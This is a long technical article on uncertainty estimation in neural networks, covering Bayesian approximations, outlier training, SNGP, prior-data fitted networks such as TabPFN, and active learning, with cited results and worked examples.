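Some approximations can't express high uncertainty in a gap between two groups of training examples. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

With Monte Carlo dropout that leaves the inputs intact, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input, so on a straight line between two points it never exceeds the larger of the variances at the ends. For mean-field Gaussians, the variance can't exceed the sum of the variances at the two points, but this bound applies only in certain places, such as the part of a line through the origin that lies closer to the origin than both points. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both points, it can be at most about 0.14 wherever this bound applies, however far apart the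 points are. Both bounds follow from the type of distribution alone, so no choice of prior or training method can remove them.

The cause is the assumption that the output weights are independent. Consider a network with two hidden units,

$$f(x) = w_1 \max(0, x) + w_2 \max(0, x - 1)$$

and suppose we know that the function is zero at $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, but nothing about the value between them. The second condition requires $2w_1 + w_2 = 0$. A distribution in which $w_2$ always equals $-2w_1$ satisfies it and still allows any value at $x = 1$, where the function equals $w_1$. If the weights are independent, the variance at $x = 2$ is $4\,\mathrm{Var}(w_1) + \mathrm{Var}(w_2)$, which is at least four times the variance at $x = 1$. Certainty at $x = 2$ then forces certainty at $x = 1$.

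A variance that is smallest in the middle can be correct. The exact error bar of the three-point line fit has this shape, because the two ends of a straight line determine its middle. So Foong and colleagues checked what exact inference would give for a network trained on two clusters of data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a Gaussian process equivalent to an infinitely wide network agreed closely, and both gave much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. The mean-field and dropout approximations gave as little uncertainty between the clusters as at them.

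Deeper networks could in principle avoid the problem, since Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, both approximations can match any continuous mean and variance over a bounded region. But training didn't find such solutions. Between the clusters, the error bars were often about ten times too narrow, and adding layers didn't help. Even when the researchers started from weights that gave suitably wide error bars, further training removed the extra uncertainty, so the training objective is at least partly responsible.

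*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more favourable view of depth. In its example, the predictions of a mean-field network with three hidden layers were clearly less certain between clusters, though the effect was weaker than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The two results are compatible, since an example shows only that training can succeed.

The Laplace approximation can avoid the problem if it keeps the correlations between weights. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that a version with a linearised network estimated uncertainty between clusters of data far better than mean-field inference did. However, this version is harder to scale to large networks. The diagonal version assumes independent weights, so sampling networks from it has the same limitation as mean-field inference.

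### The exact average can also fail

Even the exact posterior average can give bad predictions, so better approximations won't always help. In 2021, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to average over image classifiers, and found that the average was more accurate than a single network on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images but less accurate on many corrupted ones.

They explained this with inputs that never vary during training. In handwritten digit images, the pixels in the corners are always black, with a value of zero, so the weights attached to them have no effect on the likelihood. Weight decay sets these weights to zero in a MAP network, but in the posterior they keep the full spread of the prior. Suppose there are 100 such pixels, each with a weight of standard deviation 0.1, and noise raises every pixel to 0.5. The signal into a hidden unit then changes by a random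 amount with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.5$. The noise in these pixels has no effect on the MAP network, but it affects each network in the average in a different, arbitrary way.

This is partly desirable in a Bayesian model, because one can't learn from the training data what a bright corner pixel means. But people know that it means nothing, and the usual Gaussian prior doesn't include this knowledge. The extra uncertainty also passes through later layers, where it can change the prediction as well as lower the confidence.

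Francesco D'Angelo and Christian Henning argued in 2022 that even exact inference doesn't guarantee high uncertainty away from the data. Far from the training examples, the posterior depends mostly on which functions the prior makes plausible. That is determined by the network's architecture and weight prior, which people usually choose for accuracy or convenience. Only some priors over functions, such as Gaussian processes with standard kernels, make uncertainty grow with distance from the data.

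The prior can matter a lot. In the classifier with one weight, widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 raises the exact average at $x = 10$ from 79% to 98%, with the same two examples. The wider prior makes large weights plausible, and large negative weights fit the data so badly that almost all the remaining probability lies on positive ones. A symmetric Gaussian fits such a lopsided posterior poorly, so the Laplace approximation gives only 80% with the wider prior, which in this case is an error towards caution.

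This seems to conflict with a proof by Kristiadi and colleagues that a larger prior variance lowers the confidence of the Laplace approximation. They kept the trained weights fixed and changed only the spread around them, but a different prior would normally change the trained weights too.

### Reasoning over many hypotheses

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio extends the case against point estimates to the safety of highly capable AI. Maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning tend to settle on one explanation of the data even when others fit equally well. More data may not resolve this, because different causal models can fit even unlimited observations and still predict different effects for the same action. An AI that relies on one explanation could therefore be confidently wrong about whether an action is harmful.

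Bengio proposes training a neural network to approximate a posterior over hypotheses, with a prior that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. Before acting, the AI would search for a hypothesis $H$ for which the joint probability that $H$ is true and the action causes harm exceeds a threshold. If it found one, it would reject the action. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and a hypothesis with a probability of 2% gives a 90% probability of harm. The joint probability is 1.8%, so the AI would reject the action even if every other hypothesis predicted that it was safe.

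The threshold has to be very low if there are many hypotheses. A hundred hypotheses that each have a probability of 0.5% and predict certain harm would all fall below a 1% threshold, even though together they make harm 50% likely.

Sceptics reply that a posterior over networks may share the mistakes of a single network. If every chicken in the training data stood in a farmyard, many networks that fit the data will recognise farmyards instead of chickens. Most of the posterior may lie on such networks, and their average will then confidently label an empty farmyard as a chicken, much as an ensemble would. A better prior could prevent this, but it might then be possible to build the same preference into the training of an ordinary network. Defenders answer that an explicit posterior could still take less compute than a huge ensemble, or be easier to interpret or prove things about. Nobody can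 settle the dispute without a working method to test.

Bengio's proposal depends less on the prior than averaging does, because the correct hypothesis needs only enough probability to exceed the threshold, not most of the total. Its prior is also over explanations instead of network weights. But a short description isn't necessarily true. For example, "chickens are found in farmyards" is shorter than a description of a chicken.

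The approximation could also miss the correct hypothesis, which Bengio considers the most serious danger. The AI could then be confidently wrong about harm, whereas including a false hypothesis would usually just make it too cautious. Sampling from the trained network wouldn't reveal the omission, because the network would almost never produce the missing hypothesis. Bengio suggests searching with a second, more exploratory model and making sure that the AI considers every theory in the scientific literature that fits the data. If that worked, the AI would miss only theories that humans have missed too.

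## Can a network be trained or designed to be unsure away from its data?

Researchers can make a single network less confident on many unfamiliar inputs without averaging over weights, but no current method does this for all of them. Training on artificial outliers helps mostly with inputs that resemble those outliers. Output layers that measure an input's distance from the training data help when that distance is large, but they depend on the earlier layers keeping unfamiliar inputs distinct from familiar ones. Prior-data fitted networks instead train on many synthetic datasets to learn how uncertain predictions should be given a small dataset.

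### Training on artificial outliers

The usual loss depends only on the training examples, so it gives a network no reason to be unsure elsewhere. Hein and colleagues added a term that does. They generate noise images $Z$ that belong to none of the classes, and minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_k \log p(k \mid Z)\Big]$$

The second term is the logarithm of the confidence on noise, which is lowest when every class has the same probability. In the experiments, $\lambda$ was 1 and half of each training batch was noise. The researchers made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result.

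A network can satisfy this loss on the sampled noise and still be confident on images close to it. The worst-case version therefore penalises the highest confidence anywhere near each noise image:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\lVert u - Z\rVert_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_k \log p(k \mid u)\Big]$$

Each pixel can change by up to 30% of its range. Finding the exact maximum confidence within this limit is infeasible, so the method takes 40 small steps that raise it and trains on the resulting image.

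The table shows the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 classifier under each kind of training.

| Images | Normal training | With noise | With worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Blurred noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
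| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The error rate on familiar images hardly changed. However, neither version lowered confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains small colour photographs much like those in CIFAR-10 but of different things. A network can learn to recognise noise without learning which photographs fall outside its classes, so it stays confident on outliers that resemble its training data.

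How hard an outlier is depends on what the network was built to classify. When the researchers trained a house-number classifier in the same worst-case way, its confidence on images of classrooms fell from 72% to 15%.

Real photographs make better outliers than noise. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, tested outlier exposure, which trains the network to give equal probability to every class on a large collection of unrelated images, in this case 300,000. They set a confidence threshold that 95% of familiar images pass and measured the share of unfamiliar images that also pass it. Averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images, that share fell from 51% to 12% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but only from 77% to 60% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. The method also needs outliers that resemble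 the unfamiliar inputs the network will later receive, which someone modelling new alloys may not have.

### An extra class that wins far from the data

A network trained on outliers is still piecewise affine, so its confidence still approaches 100% far enough from its training data. When Rashid and colleagues multiplied noise images by 10,000, every image passed the threshold of the CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure.

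Their own method adds a class that means "none of these". If $h_j(x)$ are the values in the last hidden layer, the extra class has the logit

$$z_{\text{extra}}(x) = \sum_j w_j\, h_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0$$

The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the same values without the squares. In the outermost region of a ReLU network, the hidden values grow in proportion to distance, so the ordinary logits grow linearly and the extra logit grows quadratically. Rashid and colleagues prove that the extra class eventually becomes the most probable in almost every direction, under a condition like the one in the original theorem about ReLU networks. For other architectures, they prove only that confidence in an ordinary class can't converge to 100%.

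The guarantee doesn't specify how far from the data an input must be before the extra class becomes the most probable. Suppose that at distance $t$ one class has a logit of $0.5t$, another has 0, and the extra class has $0.01t^2 - 5$. At a distance of 40, the first class still has a probability of 99.99%. The extra class overtakes it at about 59, and by 70 the first class's probability has fallen to 0.01%.

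The researchers trained the extra class on the same 300,000 images to make it useful closer to the training data. None of the scaled noise then passed the CIFAR-10 threshold, and only 6.0% of the ordinary unfamiliar images did. An extra class without the squares did about as well on the ordinary images, at 5.7%, but was unreliable far from the training data, where an average of 20% of the scaled noise passed. The standard error was 20 points over five training runs, which is what one complete failure and four successes would give.

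### Measuring distance from the data

An ordinary classifier's confidence reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between classes, not how far it lies from the training data. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, argue that good uncertainty requires the second distance. If nothing is known about outcomes on unfamiliar inputs, the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is

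$$p(y \mid x) = r(x)\, p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) + \big(1 - r(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}$$

where $r(x)$ is the probability that the input is familiar and $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, a model that is 95% confident about an input with a 40% chance of being familiar should report only 44%.

Their method, SNGP, replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process. Its kernel makes two inputs similar when their hidden features $h$ are close:

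$$k(x, x') = e^{-\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert^2/2}$$

An exact Gaussian process returns to its prior, which favours no class, when an input's features are far from those of every training input. But this layer measures distance between features, and the earlier layers determine which differences between inputs those features keep.

### Feature collapse

A network that classifies cats, chickens and dogs needs only the features that separate those animals, so it may map a horse to the same features as a dog. Every later layer will then treat the two alike, and a Gaussian process that takes those features as input will be as certain about the horse as about the dog. This mapping of unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones is called feature collapse.

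Training can encourage feature collapse, in which a network gives different inputs nearly the same features. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) analysed networks trained jointly with a Gaussian process in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. Once the model fits the data, the main term left to reduce is $\log\lvert K + \sigma^2 I\rvert$, where $K$ contains the similarities between training examples and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. For two examples with similarity $\rho$, the determinant is $(1+\sigma^2)^2 - \rho^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, it falls from 1.21 to 0.21 as the features move together and $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1. The network can therefore lower its loss by moving features closer together, and unfamiliar inputs may end up among the familiar ones.

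Ordinary classifiers show a related effect, neural collapse, in which inputs of the same class get nearly identical features late in training. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects the two effects and uses this to get uncertainty estimates from classifiers without retraining them.

To prevent collapse, SNGP tries to keep distances between features within fixed multiples of distances between inputs:

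$$L_1 \lVert x - x'\rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \le L_2 \lVert x - x'\rVert$$

The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from moving the features far. SNGP relies on residual blocks, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$. If the correction stretches distances by at most a factor $\alpha < 1$, a block can shrink a distance to no less than $1 - \alpha$ times its original size. Spectral normalisation enforces this limit by scaling down any weight matrix that stretches its input too much.

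This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, distances can shrink to 0.1% of their original size or grow 58-fold, so the bound alone doesn't rule out near-collapse.

The experiments do not settle how much spectral normalisation helps. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested one earlier method that combines a network with a Gaussian process. Without the distance constraint, it was less certain about a house number than about a CIFAR-10 image in 49.8% of pairs, which is no better than chance, although its accuracy was 93.6%. With the constraint, the figure was 95.9%. But the unconstrained network also had a different architecture, without residual connections. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) compared the same residual network with and without spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10 and found little difference.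 The residual connections may therefore account for most of the improvement. However, that test limited the stretch to 3, and the proof requires it to be less than 1.

### How well do distance-aware networks work?

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, SNGP reduced the calibration error from 0.153 for an ordinary network to 0.090, close to the 0.087 of a ten-network ensemble. SNGP took about 6 milliseconds per image, compared with 38 for the ensemble. When Liu and colleagues used only the Gaussian process or only spectral normalisation, the error was about 0.18, worse than for the ordinary network.

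SNGP can become overconfident away from its data as the training set grows. It approximates the Gaussian process by a weighted sum of 1,024 random cosine functions to keep the computation fast. With enough examples, the data determine all the weights even if every example lies in the same region, just as many measurements near zero fixed the straight line at $x = 10$. van Amersfoort and colleagues show this in a one-dimensional regression with a gap in the data. SNGP's error bars in the gap were wide with 1,000 examples, but with a million they were as narrow as those at the data. Their own model approximates the Gaussian process by a few representative points, and its error bars in the gap stayed wide.

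In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) asked whether the special output layer is necessary. They trained an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of the training images. A low density under these Gaussians indicates epistemic uncertainty. The softmax probabilities still describe aleatoric uncertainty, such as whether an ambiguous digit is a 4 or a 9.

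For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, they measured how often a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| Feature density | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Ensemble of five | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |

Feature density roughly matched the ensemble and needed a fifth as much training. But it improved on the ordinary softmax by less than three percentage points on the two sets of photographs most like CIFAR-10. It also leaves the classifier's confidence unchanged, so users have to choose a density below which to distrust the answer.

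Rashid and colleagues found that feature density detected scaled noise perfectly but was weaker on realistic images. For CIFAR-10, 38% of unfamiliar images passed as familiar under feature density, compared with 6% under their extra class. This comparison favours the extra class, because its training included outlier images. For handwritten digits, 48% of unfamiliar images passed under feature density, compared with 11% under the ordinary classifier's confidence. The digit classifier was a small network without residual connections, a type in which Mukhoti and colleagues had observed feature collapse.

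### Learning uncertainty from synthetic datasets

Outlier training and distance-aware layers both require someone to decide what counts as unfamiliar. A prior-data fitted network, or PFN, instead requires a decision about which datasets are plausible. Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021, and its best-known product is TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Training repeats these steps:

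1. Draw a random rule that relates features to outcomes.
2. Generate a small dataset from the rule and hide some of the outcomes.
3. Give the network the visible examples, called the context, together with the features of a hidden example, called the query.
4. Adjust the weights to make the hidden outcome more probable.

The trained network takes a real labelled dataset as context and predicts in a single pass, without changing its weights.

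Step 4 is maximum likelihood, the same objective that makes an ordinary network ignore alternative explanations. Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, write the expected loss for a context $D$ and query $x$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\big] = C + \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\big\Vert\, q(\cdot \mid x, D)\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the network's prediction, $p$ is the posterior predictive under the synthetic prior, and $C$ doesn't depend on the network. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero only when $q$ and $p$ are equal, so the ideal network outputs the posterior predictive.

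The earlier example of a single successful trial shows why. Suppose each synthetic task has a success rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the context is one success. High rates produce this context more often than low ones, and across all tasks with this context the next trial succeeds two thirds of the time. The network therefore minimises its expected loss by predicting 2/3. An ordinary fit to one of these tasks predicts 100%, because it doesn't use data from the tasks that began the same way and continued differently. PFN training includes those tasks, so uncertainty about the rule becomes variation between training examples, which maximum likelihood can learn.

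The guarantee covers only datasets that the prior generates. A PFN is itself a point estimate, so a real dataset unlike the synthetic ones is out of distribution for it. Even with an ideal network, the error bars widen away from the context only if the prior contains rules that agree on the context and differ elsewhere.

The prior can also have unintended effects. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, show that common priors link the distribution of the features to the rule for the outcomes. A query's features then count as evidence about the rule, even before its outcome is known. If the real data don't fit the prior, this can improve the model's fit to the features but worsen its predictions of the outcomes.

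### How close do trained models come to the ideal?

Trained PFNs come close to the ideal prediction where researchers can compute it. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) built a prior with realistic features and outcomes from small random neural networks, then compared a PFN trained on this prior with long sampling runs that approximate the posterior predictive. The sampler was slightly better, mainly at context sizes that were rare in training.

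The priors of production models are too complex for this check, so the researchers trained several copies of the model TabICLv2 and measured how often two copies chose different classes on real data. Beyond about 10,000 synthetic datasets, more training data reduced this disagreement only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Averaging eight full-size copies gave better predictions than the average single copy on all 51 real datasets in one benchmark. But the copies can still share mistakes, because they all learned from the same prior.

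*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes on standard test functions. The score for each 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it missed the true value, so lower is better. The scores below are for data with very little noise, in units of the outcome's standard deviation.

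| Function | Inputs | Examples | Gaussian process (width + penalty) | TabPFN (width + penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 10 | 100 | 0.11 + 0.00 | 2.27 + 0.19 |
| Wing weight | 10 | 400 | 0.026 + 0.007 | 0.082 + 0.000 |
| Buckling | 4 | 40 | 0.04 + 1.52 | 0.66 + 0.00 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 400 | 1.19 + 0.39 | 0.47 + 0.03 |

TabPFN did badly on Griewank, and its intervals on wing weight were about four times as wide as the noise required, but in both cases it erred by being too cautious. The clearest overconfidence in the table was the Gaussian process's on the buckling problem, where its intervals were narrow and often missed the true value. The Gaussian processes used default settings, and a different kernel greatly improved the Rosenbrock result.

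The test points in this comparison were spread across each function's domain, so the comparison provides little evidence about extrapolation. *TabularMath* (2026) tested TabPFN v2.5 beyond its training range, on tables generated from arithmetic problems. The median share of variation explained fell from 99.9% to 76%, and only 7.8% of the answers were exactly right. These results show that errors grow outside the range, but they don't show whether the error bars widen too.

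Small contexts also cause what Shi and colleagues call limited-context bias. The posterior predictive is calibrated across the tasks in its prior, but it can be systematically wrong for any particular task. For example, if the true success rate is 90%, the ideal predicted probability of success after one trial is 2/3 following a success and 1/3 following a failure, which averages 63% when weighted by how often each outcome occurs.

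On seven real tasks, Shi and colleagues built 95% intervals for the average outcome by perturbing the observed outcomes and rerunning the model. These intervals contained a reference value, estimated from much more data, only 61–84% of the time. Widening each interval by the largest shift from any perturbation raised coverage to 97–100%. The poor coverage is a result for the resampling method, not for TabPFN's own intervals, which describe single noisy outcomes.

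### Separating noise from ignorance

A standard PFN gives one distribution for the next observation, which combines noise with uncertainty about the rule (epistemic uncertainty). Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *Decoupled PFNs*, prove that the two can't be separated using this distribution alone. If the prediction is Gaussian with variance 1, the noise variance could be 0.9 and the epistemic variance 0.1, or the reverse. Both cases give the same prediction and training loss. A loop that searches for epistemic uncertainty could therefore use its queries on inputs that are merely noisy.

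The synthetic data generator computes the noiseless outcome before adding noise, so that outcome is available as a training target. Bergna and colleagues therefore fine-tuned TabPFN v2.5 and a similar model to predict the noiseless outcome and the noise variance separately. The spread of the prediction for the noiseless outcome is the epistemic uncertainty.

The noise estimate is also biased, because training minimises the squared error of the log variance. If variances of 0.01 and 1 are equally plausible, the output that minimises this error is their geometric mean, 0.1, although their average is about 0.5. This makes the combined error bar too narrow. The split also relies on the synthetic noise resembling real noise.

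The proof does not rule out methods that add other assumptions. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) uses the logits of an unmodified TabPFN to produce a set of plausible class probabilities, whose size indicates epistemic uncertainty. On a benchmark of real tables, the sets were small and often contained the true probabilities.

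## What does poor uncertainty do to active learning?

Active learning can do no better than labelling examples at random when uncertainty estimates are poor, because it skips inputs on which the model is confidently wrong. Better estimates have limited benefit, because a label is useful if it improves the model's predictions across all the inputs it will receive, and uncertainty about a single input is only a rough guide to that improvement.

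### Entropy, margin and BALD

Entropy measures how spread out a classifier's probabilities are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when the classifier is certain and largest when every class is equally probable. The margin is the gap between the two largest probabilities, and margin sampling labels the inputs with the smallest gap. With two classes, entropy and margin always rank inputs in the same order, but with more classes the rankings can differ. Suppose a classifier of cats, chickens and dogs gives one photograph probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another 40%, 30% and 30%. The first has a margin of 0 and an entropy of 0.69, while the second has a margin of 0.1 and an entropy of 1.09. Margin sampling would therefore select the first photograph, while entropy sampling would select the second.

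Neither score separates noise from ignorance. BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, is an attempt to do so that Neil Houlsby and colleagues proposed in 2011. It is the mutual information between the label and the weights, meaning the amount by which learning the label should reduce uncertainty about the weights, on average. For an ensemble of $M$ networks with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average prediction $\bar p$, it is

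$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, which measures total uncertainty. The second is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, which estimates the part due to noise. The difference between the two terms measures how much the networks disagree.

Suppose two networks classify photographs as dogs or chickens. The table shows the probability each network assigns to "dog" for three photographs. The misread photograph shows a chicken.

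| Photograph | Network 1 | Network 2 | Entropy | Margin | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Disputed | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Misread | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.998 | 0 |

Entropy and margin give the same score to the blurry photograph and the one the networks disagree on. BALD selects the second, because its label would show which network is right. This is the main argument for using epistemic uncertainty as the score.

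When both networks output 50%, though, that doesn't always indicate noise. Kang and colleagues found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs often drift towards the overall class frequencies. If both networks output 50% for that reason, BALD is zero even though a few labels could improve their predictions a lot. Entropy would select the input.

A single network always has a BALD score of zero, because its prediction is the same as the average prediction. Someone with only one network can still use entropy or margin, but can't tell a blurry photograph from one that several networks would disagree about.

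### Confident mistakes stay in the pool

All three scores rank the misread photograph last or tied for last. The loop will not select it for labelling until it has used up the photographs with less certain predictions, unless training on labels for other photographs changes the networks' predictions for this one.

Suppose 500 photographs in a pool of 10,000 show chickens in an unusual setting, and both networks misclassify all of them. A random batch of 100 would include about five. A batch chosen by entropy would include none as long as at least 100 other photographs have less certain predictions. If the networks keep misclassifying the 500, their accuracy on the pool can't exceed 95%, whichever other photographs the loop selects. The collected labels wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because none of them would be for those 500 photographs.

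In a two-class classifier, overconfidence that temperature scaling could correct does no harm to active learning, because it doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence. The harm comes from a model that is more confident on the inputs it gets wrong than on those it gets right.

### Fluorine, iron and random choice

The networks that Dale and colleagues trained without fluorine compounds show how this can happen with real data. A single network's average error was 0.036 electronvolts per atom on familiar materials and 1.091 on fluorine compounds. The researchers set aside 20% of the fluorine compounds for testing and used the rest as the pool. They then added between 5% and 100% of the pool to the original training data, starting with the compounds on which five networks disagreed most, and retrained. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

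Choosing data at random worked at least as well as choosing by disagreement until the training data included about 20% of the pool. The researchers also tried a measure of uncertainty that takes less computation, the spread of predictions across 500 altered copies of one trained network. Choosing by this spread did not beat random choice until they had added about half the pool.

Even the smallest addition of fluorine compounds reduced the error to about 0.3, and adding the whole pool reduced it to about 0.06. Most of that improvement came from having any fluorine compounds at all, which a random sample provides just as well.

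Iron served as a control, because earlier work had shown that such networks predict iron compounds well without training on them. Leaving these compounds out of training raised the error only from 0.037 to 0.064. Choosing compounds by the networks' disagreement was consistently slightly better than choosing at random, but the difference was within the variation between runs. The error was so small that even a perfect selection rule could have reduced it only a little.

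Dale and colleagues repeated the experiment with random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many decision trees. Choosing examples at random again worked at least as well as choosing them by disagreement, for both fluorine and iron. They conclude that at least part of the problem comes from the data rather than from neural networks.

The results were similar for another property, the band gap, which determines how well a material conducts electricity. No source of uncertainty beat random choice on fluorine compounds. On iron compounds, the networks' disagreement beat random choice on average, though the error bars overlapped, and the tree models' disagreement beat it after the first 20% of the pool.

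These experiments don't prove that poor uncertainty caused the failure, because they include no accurate uncertainty for comparison. They are also a harsh test, because every compound in the pool contained fluorine, so the error bars could help only by showing which of these compounds would be most useful. In a mixed pool, the wider error bars on fluorine compounds could have directed the loop towards them. Rescaling the error bars to match errors on familiar materials generally didn't help.

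### Does better epistemic uncertainty choose better labels?

The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues suggests that methods designed to measure epistemic uncertainty often choose worse examples to label than simple margin sampling does. It covers the CIFAR-10 photographs and two tabular datasets, one describing handwritten letters in 26 classes and the other synthetic, with a million rows in five classes. For the letters and photographs, active learning started with 1,000 labels and added 1,000 per round. For the synthetic data, it started with 100 and added 100 per round.

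The scores below are accuracies averaged over all rounds, so a method that learns quickly from few labels does better.

| Model and rule | Letters | Synthetic table | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random | 93.4% | 87.5% | 79.4% |
| Single network, margin | 95.9% | 89.0% | 81.5% |
| With label smoothing, margin | 97.1% | 89.3% | 81.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, epistemic | 96.2% | 65.5% | 81.7% |
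| Monte Carlo dropout, total | 96.3% | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| Laplace approximation, epistemic | 94.6% | 57.4% | 75.3% |
| Laplace approximation, total | 94.6% | 80.0% | 77.5% |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic | 96.0% | 78.3% | 84.3% |
| Deep ensemble, total | 95.9% | 85.7% | 84.3% |

On the synthetic table, random choice and margin sampling with a single network both beat every method that estimates epistemic uncertainty. On the letters table, dropout and some ensembles beat single-network margin sampling by less than half a percentage point. Label smoothing did best on both tables, although it produces only one set of probabilities and can't represent epistemic uncertainty.

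Total uncertainty was usually at least as good as epistemic uncertainty from the same model, and much better on the synthetic table. Hofman and colleagues suggest this is because noise tends to be high near the boundary between classes, where labels help place the boundary. The two scores gave similar results on CIFAR-10, perhaps because few of its photographs are ambiguous.

Pool size may also explain part of the failure on the synthetic table, though the benchmark doesn't test this. Each round selected about one in 8,000 candidates there, whereas the rounds on the letters started at one in 15. A rule that takes only the most extreme scores from a huge pool is likely to select the inputs whose scores are least reliable.

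The deep ensemble did best on CIFAR-10, mostly because it makes better predictions from the same labels. With examples chosen at random, ensembles already matched the 81.5% that a single network reached with margin sampling, so ensembling by itself added about 2.1 percentage points. The deep ensemble was 2.8 points ahead of the single network with margin sampling, and better choices of which examples to label account for only about 0.7 points of that lead.

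A method's results on one dataset are a poor guide to its results on another. DUQ, a method that measures distance from the training data, scored 82.4% on CIFAR-10 with a single network but only 20.2% on the letters. A score that low suggests the classifier itself failed to learn, whatever labels it received.

One could still defend epistemic uncertainty by arguing that these methods estimate it badly. Hofman and colleagues allow for this, noting that a rule can only be as good as the estimate behind it. Testing the defence requires an active learning loop in which the true epistemic uncertainty is known.

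### Choosing by the true excess error

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. They first observe that common measures of epistemic uncertainty, such as BALD, estimate the excess error, which is the model's expected error at an input minus that of the best possible predictor. For the disputed photograph, the average prediction is 50%. If network 1 is right and the true probability is 99%, the cross-entropy loss from predicting 50% is 0.64 higher than from predicting 99%. The difference is the same if network 2 is right, so the expected excess error is 0.64, which is exactly the BALD score.

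BALD estimates the misread photograph's excess error as zero, but the true value is $-\log 0.001 \approx 6.9$. A loop that chose photographs by their true excess error would label this one first.

The true excess error is normally unknown because it depends on the true class probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used datasets in which several people had labelled each image, and treated the share of votes for each class as its true probability. They tested seven image collections, including plankton, trees and microscope images of mouse bone. For most collections, the active learning loop started with 500 labelled images and added 500 in each of eight rounds.

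The table covers four of the collections, with only the majority label given for each image. The last two columns show the accuracy after the final round.

| Images | Average, random | Average, true excess error | Average, best standard score | Final, random | Final, true excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse bone | 77.1% | 77.5% | 79.1% | 78.0% | 80.4% |
| Pigs | 51.0% | 47.7% | 51.3% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
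| Plankton | 87.2% | 85.6% | 88.7% | 87.5% | 89.9% |
| Turkeys | 81.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% |

Averaged over the rounds, choosing by the true excess error was worse than random choice on six of the seven collections. When the networks trained on the full vote shares instead, this method stayed within 3% of random choice on all seven. Across both kinds of labels, ordinary scores such as margin, entropy and disagreement among dropout networks beat the true excess error in 79 of 81 comparisons.

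With majority labels, however, choosing by true excess error gave higher final accuracy than random choice on five of the seven collections, including all four in the table. The labels it chooses seem to help little at first and more later, which is a drawback for a method meant to save labels.

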